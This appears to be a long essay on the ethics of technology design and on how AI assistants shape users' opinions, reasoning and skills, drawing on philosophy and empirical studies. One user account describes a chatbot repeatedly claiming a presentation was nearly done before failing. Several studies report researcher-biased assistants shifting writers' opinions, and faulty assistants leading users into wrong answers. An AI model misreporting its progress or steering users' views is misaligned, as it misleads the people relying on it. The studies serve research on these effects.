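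AI models and speed bumps seem to differ in kind when it comes to intentions. A model asked to book a trip can divide the task into steps and try another airline if the first has no seats. Knowing the model's goal helps people predict what it will do next, whereas nobody needs to attribute goals to a speed bump. The goal may have come from the user, but employees also get goals from their managers. Brey accepted in 2014 that intelligent systems have "intentional states of some sort", and Illies and Meijers allowed that such artefacts might one day require new concepts of agency. A model's success at planning doesn't show whether it experiences anything while it plans.

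People can morally assess a speed bump only as a design. They can assess a model that way too, but they can also object to a particular step, such as lying to the airline, and tell the model why it was wrong. The model may then change its plan, so Brey's contrast between arguing with a driver and digging up a bump only partly fits the model. But a changed plan doesn't prove that the model understood the objection, because it may have been trained to give way to any objection.

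Responsibility is the most doubtful of the four. Brey thought that artificial systems lacked free will and couldn't feel pleasure or pain, so it made no sense to praise or blame them. He proposed calling a system a "quasi-moral agent" if it could make moral decisions without being fully responsible for them. Semler (2025) disputes part of this reasoning in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, arguing that moral agency requires the capacity to act, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding, and that none of these requires consciousness.

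If Semler is right, an entity without consciousness could be a moral agent, so a model's lack of feelings wouldn't be enough to show that it can't be responsible. But someone would still have to show that a particular language model has moral understanding, and until then a company that deploys the model has no good reason to pass the blame to it.

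## What designers can do about the influence of their products

If people are responsible for what artefacts do, designers are among the first responsible, because they can change a product before anyone uses it. Verbeek argues that design is a moral activity whether or not designers think of it that way. Ethics is about how to act, and a product helps determine how its users act by making some actions easier and others harder, so designers are doing "ethics by other means".

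Engineers already ask whether a product's purpose is good and whether it works safely. A microwave oven passes both tests if it heats food without hurting anyone. Verbeek wants engineers to also ask how the oven affects people's habits when it works as intended.

### From influence to responsibility

Verbeek reasons that since technologies always influence what people do, "we had better try to give this influence a desirable form". This is a good reply to designers who say their products have no influence. But it doesn't follow that designers should choose a direction and steer people towards it. Teachers can't avoid influencing their pupils' political opinions, and most people conclude that teachers should be aware of this and hold back. Designers can hold back too. If a navigation screen that ranks routes by minutes makes drivers hurry, its designers could let drivers choose the ranking.

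Designers' duty to plan a product's influence also depends on whether they could have foreseen that influence, whether they can do anything about it, and whether it matters. They have no duty to study trivial influences, such as the effect of paper clips on office life.

Verbeek suggests that designers can, at a minimum, check whether a product will have undesirable influences. More ambitiously, they can also build in influences they consider desirable. His argument provides good support for a duty to check, at least for effects that designers could foresee. A duty to build in desirable influences needs further support, because designers would also have to show that the behaviour they want to encourage is good, that the product will bring it about, and that they have the right to promote it.

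In 1995, the Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis proposed "moralising" devices instead of people. *Technology design as experimental ethics* (Verbeek, 2013) recounts that he was tired of environmentalists moralising about showers, lamps and driving styles, and thought ordinary life would become impossible if people had to reflect on every such detail. A water-saving showerhead could limit the water, and a turnstile could make sure that passengers had tickets. This proposal is most persuasive where people already share the goal but forget about it.

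Verbeek's own example is Eternally Yours, a group of Dutch industrial designers who noticed that people throw most products away long before they wear out. The group tried to make products that people would want to keep. Sigrid Smits designed a couch with a pattern stitched into the velour that becomes visible only as the fabric wears. Sven Adolph designed an electric heater with ceramic shells around it that the owner arranges to direct the warmth. The heater has to stand in the middle of the room, so people sit around it, much as families once sat around the hearth, whose loss Borgmann regretted.

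Verbeek expects owners to become more attached to these objects than to ordinary ones, but he doesn't report how long anyone kept them. An owner who got tired of arranging the shells might replace the heater sooner.

### Anticipating a product's influence

Verbeek calls his method for predicting such effects "mediation analysis". In the version that Verbeek published in 2013, designers work through three questions:

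1. Where does the product act on people? It may act on the body, as a turnstile does, or supply information, as an energy meter does. It may also change the surroundings, as a reliable train service does for people deciding whether to drive.
2. What form does the influence take? It may coerce, persuade, seduce or decide for people.
3. What does it affect? It may affect one person's experience or actions, or a group's shared ideas or practices.

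The answers can combine in 48 ways. Designers don't have to consider every combination, since the list is only meant to prompt their imagination.

Designers then evaluate each influence they have found, intended or not, by looking for arguments for and against it. They ask whether its form is acceptable and consider its eventual outcomes, which may be very different from what they planned. A speed bump, for example, may attract skateboarders.

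Verbeek applies this to a system for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a serious lung disease. Patients need enough exercise to slow the disease but mustn't overexert themselves. Sensors on the body record their activity and condition, and a website advises them how much to exercise. In an ordinary ethical review, reviewers would ask whether the system is safe, reliable and not too invasive.

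Mediation analysis also covers effects on daily life. Constant measurement may lead patients to see their whole lives in medical terms. They gain control over their treatment but also become more responsible when it goes wrong. Nurses may spend less time talking to patients and more time keeping the system running. Verbeek suggests that designers could limit patients to checking their condition twice a day, and that the rules for using the system could require regular visits to a nurse or doctor.

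These questions are worth asking, and asking them takes little effort before the system is built. But the first remedy is itself a guess, because a patient who is short of breath at night may find a locked screen more frightening than a bad reading. Designers would have to ask patients to find out.

Supporters of constructive technology assessment see the development of technology as a kind of evolution, in which companies produce variations, and markets and regulations select among them. Unlike biological mutations, these variations are made by designers, who can anticipate what will be selected. The organisers of an assessment therefore bring users, companies, pressure groups and designers together while the design can still change, and try to reach agreement on it.

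Verbeek thinks this procedure pays too little attention to the product's influence. People at such a meeting may discuss what they want from the product without asking what it will do to them. He would put that question on the agenda and give them the vocabulary of mediation to answer it. At a meeting about the lung system, nurses could say which conversations with patients they expected to lose. Verbeek admits that the participants still won't predict every effect.

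### Force and visibility

*Design for Socially Responsible Behavior* (Tromp, Hekkert and Verbeek, 2011) distinguishes the four forms of influence by how strongly the user feels the influence and whether the user notices it.

| | The user notices it | The user doesn't notice it |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | **Coercive:** a speed camera | **Decisive:** a building without lifts, which makes people take the stairs |
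| **Weak** | **Persuasive:** a campaign for healthy eating | **Seductive:** a coffee machine in a hallway, which gets colleagues talking |

Tromp and colleagues mention that engineers can hardly improve the heating system of an electric kettle, although people waste a lot of energy by boiling water they don't need. A designer could try to change this habit in any of the four ways. A coercive kettle would make the user enter the number of cups and heat no more than that. A persuasive kettle would show the cost of the extra water. A seductive one might have a large one-cup mark just where people look while filling it. A decisive one would hold only two cups, and most buyers would think of it as just a small kettle.

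The same kettle can belong in different cells for different people, because the grid classifies the user's experience. Once someone realises why the one-cup mark is so large, its influence on them becomes persuasive. A family of five may find the two-cup kettle coercive, and if they boil it three times for every round of tea, it may not save any energy. The grid helps designers think of options, but designers still need to test those options.

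Tromp and colleagues also advise on when to use each form. Coercion needs authority and almost unanimous agreement about the behaviour, as with slowing cars near a school. Persuasion works best when the behaviour serves the user's own aims, though it often fails when the benefit is distant, as with giving up smoking. They recommend seductive influence for issues such as integration and discrimination, where governments can't use force and where explicit arguments have little effect.

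The last recommendation is the hardest to accept. Hardly anyone would object to the coffee machine, because most people don't mind talking to colleagues. But citizens disagree about what integration should mean, and a design that changed their behaviour without their noticing would bypass that disagreement.

Designers can test a hidden influence by imagining a notice that explains it. In the Netherlands, planners paint lines that make a road look narrower so that drivers slow down. Most drivers could read a notice about this without feeling cheated. A shop that uses smells to make customers buy more than they intended would probably not want to post such a notice.

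### Value-sensitive design

Mediation analysis starts with a product's effects, whereas value-sensitive design can also start with a value. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, define a value as what a person or group considers important in life. Their method combines three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as they learn more:

- In a conceptual investigation, they work out whom the product affects, which values are at stake, and what those values mean.
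- In an empirical investigation, they use interviews, surveys, experiments or observation to study the people concerned.
- In a technical investigation, they examine how existing products support or hinder the values, and design new ones that support them better.

An early project on web browsers shows how the three fit together. It examined whether users had given informed consent to cookies, the small files that websites store on users' computers. The researchers first defined informed consent by five criteria. A user must receive the relevant information, understand it, be competent to decide, be free from pressure, and have a clear opportunity to accept or decline.

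They then used these criteria to assess how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had developed from 1995 to 1999. Users had gained more options, but both browsers still accepted every cookie by default, with no notice to new users. The researchers redesigned another browser, Mozilla, so that a sidebar showed each new cookie in colour, and users could click on an entry to learn more about the cookie or manage it.

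Evaluating the design led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. People who face constant requests for consent stop reading them and accept or decline by habit. Cookie banners are a familiar example today. The team could hardly have deduced this problem from the definition of consent, which is a good reason to repeat the investigations.

The method also requires designers to consider "indirect stakeholders", people affected by a product they never use. In another project, researchers put large screens in offices to show a live view of a public plaza. The office workers might benefit, but the people crossing the plaza hadn't agreed to appear on the screens. The researchers surveyed 750 of these people and found that more women than men were concerned about their privacy, which a study of the office workers alone would have missed.

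Asking people what they value doesn't settle what designers ought to do. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) reports Manders-Huits's objection that value-sensitive design cannot distinguish genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims". For example, residents may all want a camera pointed at the teenagers on the corner and still be wrong to install it.

Friedman and colleagues have a partial answer in UrbanSim, a program that simulates how a city might grow under different policies. Its developers committed themselves to fairness, accountability and democracy, and distinguished these from values that only some residents held, such as walkable neighbourhoods or room for business. Fairness led them to simulate journeys on foot, which requires a more detailed map than simulating car traffic, because leaving out walking would have favoured drivers. The developers were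 open about their moral commitments, but they would still have to defend them to someone who disagreed.

Even people who agree on a value may want different products. *Bringing Religious Values Into Design* (2025) cites a study in which Western and Islamic interpretations of the same value had very different implications for design. Friedman and colleagues think certain values are universal in the abstract but vary in practice. Inuit families in igloos, for instance, have no separate rooms but protect privacy through conventions. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) adds that a community's values are hard to select and weigh fairly, and that some may not translate into design features at all.

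It is harder to say whether the method improves products. *Translating Ethical Frameworks Into User-Centred Anti-Social Behaviour Interventions* (2026) describes it as "successfully applied" to prisoner rehabilitation services in Finland and to government platforms for environmental issues. But a team can apply a method successfully and still build much the same service it would have built without it. In *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), researchers asked users how much thirteen such values mattered in system prompts, the standing instructions that companies give to chatbots. The ratings could improve a chatbot only if the company used them to rewrite its instructions.

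The browser project is better evidence in one respect, because the researchers turned a definition of consent into working features. To find out whether value-sensitive design improves products, someone would have to give the same task to teams that used the method and teams that didn't, and compare the products by testing them with users. Without such comparisons, the case for the method rests mainly on how sensible its questions are.

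### The right to steer people

Achterhuis's proposal met strong opposition in the Netherlands. Critics said that steering people with devices attacked their freedom and even their dignity, because people can't act morally unless they choose their actions. They also accused him of technocracy, since engineers would settle moral questions that belong to democratic politics.

Verbeek replies to the first charge by arguing that laws restrict freedom too. Few people think the ban on murder insults their dignity, so he asks why they should object to a speed bump where children play. He also points out that many designs invite an action without forcing it.

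The comparison with law fits a speed bump better than a turnstile. Someone can break a law in an emergency and explain the reason to a judge, but a turnstile blocks even a parent whose child has run ahead onto the platform. Designers who use force therefore need to provide for exceptions, perhaps by having staff who can open the gate.

Verbeek takes the second charge, that of technocracy, more seriously. He concedes that the moralisation of technology, unlike lawmaking, does not happen democratically. But products still have an influence when designers ignore it, and the designers alone remain responsible for that influence, which he also considers a form of technocracy. He proposes making design more democratic through constructive technology assessment.

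How much of a mandate designers need depends on who else has agreed to the design. A council that orders a speed bump answers to voters, and a shopper who buys a water-saving showerhead has chosen it. A company that changes an app overnight for millions of people has the weakest claim to users' agreement. Meetings with users would give the company better information, but nobody elected the participants, and other users can't vote them out. *The expert layperson divide in design for sustainable behaviour* says that sustainability is so complex that consumers can't follow much of the debate. Participants may therefore defer to the experts they were supposed to check.

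Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein offered a different safeguard in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They accept nudges, or small pushes towards a choice, as long as people can easily ignore them. For example, a canteen might put salads within easy reach and fried snacks further away.

Verbeek objects that this treats people as standing apart from technology and free to accept or reject its influence. He would rather citizens learn what technologies do to them and shape their lives accordingly, an ability he calls "technological literacy". But people need both this literacy and an easy way out, since some influences are hard to see and others are hard to refuse. An easy way out also helps people who don't have time to study how every canteen they eat in influences them.

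### The Collingridge dilemma and changing values

Verbeek thinks the practical obstacles to moralising technology are greater than the moral ones, because designers can't fully predict how people will use a product. For example, according to Tromp and colleagues, traffic engineers kept adding signs and lights to a junction in the north of the Netherlands without making it safer, and accidents fell only when the local government removed them all. The engineers had clearly been wrong about what their signs would do, but the case is weak evidence for removing signs elsewhere, because a junction with an unusually bad record may improve partly by chance.

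Designers who wait for evidence face the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easy to change only before people know its effects. A town that has built its shops and offices around the car can't easily rearrange them once it discovers the effects.

Mediation analysis, constructive technology assessment and value-sensitive design address the first half of the dilemma by trying to learn more early on. Van de Poel addresses the second half by proposing to delay lock-in. He regards every introduction of a new technology as a social experiment, usually one that nobody controls, and would start with small, guided introductions that leave time to adapt the technology. Friedman and colleagues similarly advise building software that its developers can easily change when unexpected values turn up.

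The Dutch 13-week scan was a guided introduction on a large scale. Because the scan was part of a study, the government could still stop it, and did, even though most pregnant women were having it. But a member of parliament was already defending the scan as a matter of parents' rights, and after a few more years it might have been much harder to withdraw.

Small trials also miss effects that depend on wide use. Once nearly every pregnant woman has a particular scan, a woman who declines it may have to explain herself, and a trial with a few hundred women in one town wouldn't reveal this pressure. Van de Poel's approach therefore works best if monitoring continues as the technology spreads and someone still has the authority to stop it.

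A technology can also change the values by which people judge it. Suppose a family starts sharing their locations by phone for safety. Five years later, the parents think that a daughter who turns this off must be hiding something. If a researcher asks whether the app respects privacy, the parents may say yes because their idea of privacy has changed. Their approval is poor evidence that the original design was good.

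Van de Poel thinks people discover some moral questions only as they live with a technology. Writing about AI, he says a change in moral ideas may be desirable if there are reasons for it beyond the fact that the technology caused it. Designers could look for such reasons by recording what people think before they start using a product, and by also asking people who never use it. If the parents and the daughter disagree about location sharing, the designers should find out why before treating the parents' view as progress.

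### Power and institutions

Critics also say that mediation theory overlooks power and institutions, which is a political version of Ritter's objection that nobody deals with a device in isolation. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, report David Kaplan's warning that the theory risks being "naïve to power" unless it engages with political economy and history. Feenberg has called for it to study how technologies form groups of people. Van Arkel and Tromp similarly argue that attempts to change behaviour can emphasise the individual's motivation and neglect social circumstances. For example, a fitness app's designers might study how to motivate a user who doesn't exercise because they have a second job and nowhere safe to run.

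Longo and Kudina reply that even apparently private uses of technology are shared and political. Their example is people who ask a language model such as ChatGPT to describe them from their earlier conversations. Many users enjoy feeling recognised at first, then notice faults. One blogger wrote that the description "sounded like me without being about me". Some users post the results online, where others compare and mock them. One Reddit user remarked that a flattering portrait fitted "basically everyone on Reddit". Over time, people learn how to get the descriptions they want and come to share expectations about how a person should present themselves.

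Following the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, Longo and Kudina hold that political meaning arises when something appears before many people who can judge it. They therefore reject the assumption that an AI system's politics lies hidden in its code. Uber drivers, for instance, have found ways to exploit surge pricing without seeing the algorithm.

This is a good answer to the objection that mediation theory can study only isolated users, but a much weaker answer to the objection about power. Reddit users can laugh at a portrait, but they can't retrain the model, and the company that can is free to ignore them. Drivers who have learned to exploit the pricing may still not know whether Uber pays two people differently for the same trip, because checking would require access to the company's records.

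The evidence is also limited because it consists of blog posts, articles, a Reddit thread and earlier studies. People who believed their portrait and told nobody are unlikely to appear in such sources, so the case shows that some users question these descriptions but not how many do.

Longo and Kudina advise designers to create "productive friction" by letting users revise and contest what a system produces, instead of only making it fluent and comforting. For example, a chatbot could offer several conflicting portraits and ask which parts were wrong. They advise policymakers to study how AI systems make people visible to others, in addition to auditing models and data. This advice is sensible. By keeping the audits, they accept that some politically important facts lie inside the system.

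Adding friction to a product may drive customers away, and the designer usually doesn't decide whether to accept that. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that values can conflict with economic objectives and power. They think designers can still help by working out an alternative that protects the value and does the same job. If a company says its intrusive design was the only reasonable choice, its own staff, campaigners and politicians can point to the alternative. The company may still refuse to build it unless a law or enough pressure from customers forces it to.

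## How AI assistants shape what people think and decide

A tenant whose heating has been broken for three weeks describes the problem to an AI assistant in a few lines and asks for a letter of complaint, which is ready within seconds. The letter includes the dates, a mention of the landlord's legal duties, a request for a repair within fourteen days and a polite closing. The tenant corrects one date and sends it.

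Mediation theory predicts that the assistant would change how and what the tenant complains about, whereas on the view that tools are neutral, it only saves the tenant half an hour. The draft would amplify what suits a formal letter, such as dates and deadlines, and reduce what doesn't, such as anger or the baby who can't sleep in the cold. Because a letter now takes almost no effort, the assistant would invite the tenant to complain in writing, and about smaller things than before. It would also inhibit alternatives, such as ringing the landlord or spending ten minutes working out whether a repair, a lower rent or an apology matters most. Losing those ten minutes would matter most for human agency, since people often work out what they want while writing.

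Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, measured amplification and reduction in short political texts. They asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs of opinion, and then to edit paragraphs that Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT had drafted on the same questions. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. They rated writers as more informative (by 23.4 points on a 100-point scale), more confident (7.8), less angry (3.7), more politically extreme (4.5) and better educated when the writers had used AI. The writers left 77 per cent of the drafts unchanged, and preferred the AI version to their own 63 per cent of the time.

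This fits the prediction about the letter. It may well suit the tenant, because a landlord is likely to take a calm, well-informed letter seriously. But readers' ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs also varied less on 22 of the 29 qualities. A housing officer who gets a hundred equally calm letters will find it harder to pick out the family with a baby in a freezing flat.

The study provides less evidence about agency. Most writers didn't want AI to make their politics look more extreme, yet they approved text that did. Röttger and colleagues then warned a new group of writers about such effects, and these writers edited the AI drafts no more often and liked them just as much. Perhaps they thought the extra clarity was worth the distortion, which would be their own choice. But they may also have missed the distortion in their drafts, because the warning described a general tendency and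 didn't identify specific sentences.

### Ihde's relations and a system that answers back

Don Ihde devised his four relations for things like glasses and thermometers, but all four occur in the tenant's case. The tenant reads the assistant's account of the law much as one reads a thermometer, which is a hermeneutic relation. The tenant speaks to the landlord through the letter, which is roughly an embodiment relation. Telling the assistant that the tone is too soft is an alterity relation. The tenant has a background relation with a spelling corrector that works unnoticed in the email program.

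The interface strongly affects how people relate to an AI system. Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann (2025), in *Materiality and Machinic Embodiment*, point out that earlier apps built on GPT models continued a text the user had begun, while ChatGPT, in 2022, presented the exchange as a chat. People used the same phones and keyboards as before and brought their habits of messaging friends. Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann conclude that this interface inclines people to treat the system as a "quasi-other", Ihde's term for something people deal with somewhat as they deal with a person.

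People can keep talking about an AI as if it had its own desires even after they learn how it was programmed. In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) had 22 people chat for a month with an AI companion called Day. Some sessions felt like using a tool and others like talking to a friend, and 11 participants said that Day had its own agenda. The researchers then showed participants the goals programmed into Day. All of them revised their view of it, but they went on using phrases such as "Day wanted depth".

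In a related study, participants compared two charts of their values, one from a questionnaire and one that the AI had inferred from their chats. Five of the 20 preferred the AI's chart. One realised she had misread some of the survey questions. Others found the AI's written reasons so persuasive that they immediately changed their view of themselves, and several suspected at the time that they were giving the AI too much credit.

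This case doesn't fit neatly into Ihde's scheme, because in an alterity relation the world is supposed to recede into the background. Day's users were interacting with a quasi-other and reading about themselves through it, just as the tenant talks to the assistant about the landlord and the law. Hermeneutic and alterity relations occur together here, which matters because a language model, unlike a thermometer, can produce arguments for its reading, whether or not the reading is right.

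Rost (2026), in *Co-Disclosing the Computer*, proposes adding a fifth relation to Ihde's four relations between humans and technology, for systems in which a language model writes the software while people are using it. In Rost's imagined example, someone sketches a garden on a blank screen, and the system adds a slider for the seasons, suggests a filter for the pond, and offers to share the drawing when the user writes "Show to Maria". Rost calls the relation "co-disclosure" because the person and the model together shape what the computer can do. The schema has arrows in both directions, which addresses Ritter's complaint that Ihde's arrows never run from the technology to the human.

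The garden is an invented example in a conceptual paper, but it shows the tool and the user's plans changing in response to each other, which the older relations leave out. A hammer, by contrast, stays the same while the carpenter learns to use it. Rost goes too far in saying that the computer is "constituted in use", because what it can become depends heavily on how a company trained the model.

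Ihde's relations can describe an AI assistant, with some stretching, but they don't predict how far people will go along with it. Experiments have found people easy to influence both when an assistant addresses them and when its words appear at the cursor, although one might expect people to be more careful when addressed.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch that later work builds on. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant biased for or against social media. These writers were twice as likely as unassisted writers to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say they held the same opinion.

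*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, tested the effect of biased suggestions in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey after the task, participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position, although most hadn't noticed that its suggestions were biased. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was about half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text.

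Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions had a stronger effect than arguments written out beforehand. Verbeek's ultrasound study lacked this kind of comparison. If the assistant had only given people new information, reading the arguments should have had about as strong an effect. An opinion seems to have more influence when it appears in the middle of a sentence someone is writing.

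Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't prevent the shift, so telling people about a hidden influence isn't always enough. Writers who know that suggestions may be biased still have to notice the bias in a sentence that sounds reasonable.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked at how this happens. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant, replaying each session and pausing it to ask what the writer had been thinking. They also analysed 1,291 logged sessions from Jakesch's experiment, including 462 without AI.

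The suggestions typically appeared after a two-second pause in typing, when people stop to think of what to say next. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one participant said. Most participants then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, and many kept it if they didn't disagree. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted one criticism after another because "they weren't wrong". In the logs, people who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for text they had accepted directly.

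The participants still felt in full control because they could delete anything. But deleting a sentence doesn't bring back the idea they would have had during the pause. In the grid that sorts influences by force and visibility, these suggestions would count as seductive because they are weak and people rarely notice them.

The experiments are good evidence that biased suggestions change what people say they think, because the experimenters assigned the assistants at random. A changed opinion isn't in itself a loss of agency, since a good book can also change someone's opinion. The interviews are more directly about agency, because they describe people who stopped looking for their own reasons. But we can't tell how common this is from 19 people reconstructing their thoughts from a replay. The assistants in these studies were also designed to favor one side, and ordinary ones may have smaller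 effects.

### Accepting an answer without checking it

An assistant in a chat window doesn't interrupt anyone, and people have time to think about what it tells them. In three experiments with 1,372 people, described in *Thinking Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Wharton School researchers Shaw and Nave tested whether people use that time to think. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

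Participants could consult an AI assistant, and did so on more than half of the questions. Hidden instructions made the assistant right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, participants got about 46 per cent of answers right without AI, 71 per cent with a correct assistant and about 31 per cent with a faulty one. Those who opened the chat followed its wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time.

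Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The difference between the correct and the faulty assistant is 0.81 on Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two proportions. Researchers usually call values above 0.8 large.

Surrendering was not obviously foolish. A correct assistant raised accuracy by 25 points and a faulty one lowered it by 15, so people who used both equally often would still have scored about five points higher than those working alone. Access to the assistant improves average accuracy if it is right more than three times in eight. People rely on calculators and railway timetables without checking them, and hardly anyone thinks they have given up their agency by doing so.

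The effect on confidence is more worrying. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that participants became more confident in their answers even when the AI was wrong about half the time. People usually check something because they doubt it. If the assistant's letter mentions a legal deadline that doesn't exist, a tenant who feels sure of the deadline has no reason to look it up.

These experiments are better evidence about reasoning than about agency. A puzzle has one correct answer, whereas what a tenant should ask a landlord for depends partly on what the tenant wants. Someone might copy the answer to a puzzle but still think hard about what to ask their landlord for.

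### Skill when the assistant is gone

People who rely on an assistant for long enough may lose the ability to do without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun to use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it afterwards.

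The researchers compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised this kind of caveat in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

Other doctors questioned what the fall meant. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggested that doctors who leave some of the searching to software may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They consider this "skill reallocation" unsafe only if hospitals let the old skill disappear, and they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov were more worried, citing a study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was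 on, as if waiting for the software's marks. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, and called for trials.

A trial from Norway has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 31.9 per cent of examinations before they had the AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after its removal. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rates before and after the AI period were practically the same. The experienced doctors' rates hardly changed.

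The Norwegian result is compatible with a small decline, but hardly with one as large as the Polish study found. The Polish decline corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, where 1 means no change, and the Norwegian range for all 13 doctors was 0.82 to 1.11. But the two studies counted different growths. Most of the Norwegian doctors also used the software for only a hundred or so examinations, and three of the beginners did fewer than 30 examinations after they stopped using it. *Reply to Henry and East* likewise reports no evidence of lost skill in a Japanese study. The doctors in that study worked both with and without AI throughout, which may have kept them in practice.

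A lasting loss of skill is therefore possible but unproven, and it wouldn't always be a loss of agency. People who gave up long division for calculators mostly did so willingly. Doctors would lose agency, though, if they didn't know what they were giving up or could no longer tell when the software had missed something.

### Gains that users report

The studies above all gave people a task and measured the result. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), several of them at Google, instead asked people what AI had done for their lives. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, they studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025, through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. The experience users reported most often was a greater sense of agency.

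Some of the gains were practical, such as fixing a door, and some concerned thinking, feelings or relationships. Gains in dealing with institutions were less common but perhaps the most impressive. Koh, a parent in Singapore, knew nothing about services for autistic children and didn't know what to ask. With AI, Koh learned enough to judge whether clinicians were worth their fees. The tenant's letter may be a gain of this kind. Without AI, someone who doesn't know the law or writes poorly in the local language might never complain. A person who would have given up loses little by skipping the ten minutes of reflection that the AI's draft replaces.

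These gains often mattered more to users than the AI's mistakes. A business owner, Rhonda, asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, because she felt it had helped her with larger things, including leaving a religious cult.

But a feeling of agency is weak evidence of agency. The writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed also felt in control, and the puzzle-solvers felt more confident when they were wrong. Beacock and colleagues warn that a psychological boost may not lead to lasting capacity. By recruiting daily users, they also left out people who had tried AI and found it useless or harmful. Even so, some participants had doubts. Travis, who was grateful for help with data analysis, worried that he was "getting dumb" when he caught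 himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum.

Koh's case is stronger because it includes something Koh could now do. To confirm gains like that, researchers would have to test whether parents who used AI got better services for their children than similar parents who didn't.

Records of real conversations can't establish on their own that people lost agency either, though they are good for finding conversations in which people might have. Researchers have analysed hundreds of thousands of conversations, and even millions, and can count how often people ask an assistant to think or decide for them. The tenant's conversation would look like a clear example of disempowerment, because it contains a short request, a finished letter and almost no editing. But the record wouldn't show whether the tenant had spent the morning discussing with a flatmate what to ask for.

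Research on learning suggests that AI's effect depends largely on what people ask it to do. A Stanford review, which Education Week reported in November 2026, found that students generally learned more when AI explained things than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. Learning is a kind of performance, but it is closer to agency than a score on a single task is, because students keep what they have learned when they no longer have the assistant.

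### HumanAgencyBench

If the way an assistant helps makes a difference, developers need a way to check it. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built a test to do this, *HumanAgencyBench*. They define human agency as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future by acting in their environment, and they chose six behaviours by which an assistant could support it.

For each behaviour, they used one language model to generate thousands of messages from imaginary users, and kept 500 that were varied and suitable. Another model, OpenAI's o3, graded the assistants' replies. Each reply starts with ten points and loses points for each fault. For example, when a student asks for hints but not the answer, an assistant loses seven points for giving the answer and four for asking no guiding questions. The table shows the average scores of 25 models.

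| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask clarifying questions** | Leaves out information that the assistant needs | 24.2% |
| **Avoid value manipulation** | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, above something like money | 42.1% |
| **Correct misinformation** | Includes one false statement in a long message | 39.6% |
| **Defer important decisions** | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
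| **Encourage learning** | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| **Maintain social boundaries** | Proposes a personal or professional relationship, such as being a boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall, but they did worst at leaving users' unusual values alone, with 25.1 per cent.

The newest models in the test, GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, date from 2025. Their makers have since replaced them, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants. Those assistants may not do better, because newer models in the test did not always outscore older ones. The newest three asked clarifying questions far more often than most older models, scoring between 62 and 81 per cent. But on social boundaries, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7 per cent, while the older Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent.

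Sturgeon and colleagues also asked 468 people to judge some of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3 scored 0.58 against people's average verdict, while individuals scored only 0.32 against the average of the others. This suggests that o3 is a fair substitute for a panel of ordinary people, though ordinary people disagree a lot about what supports agency.

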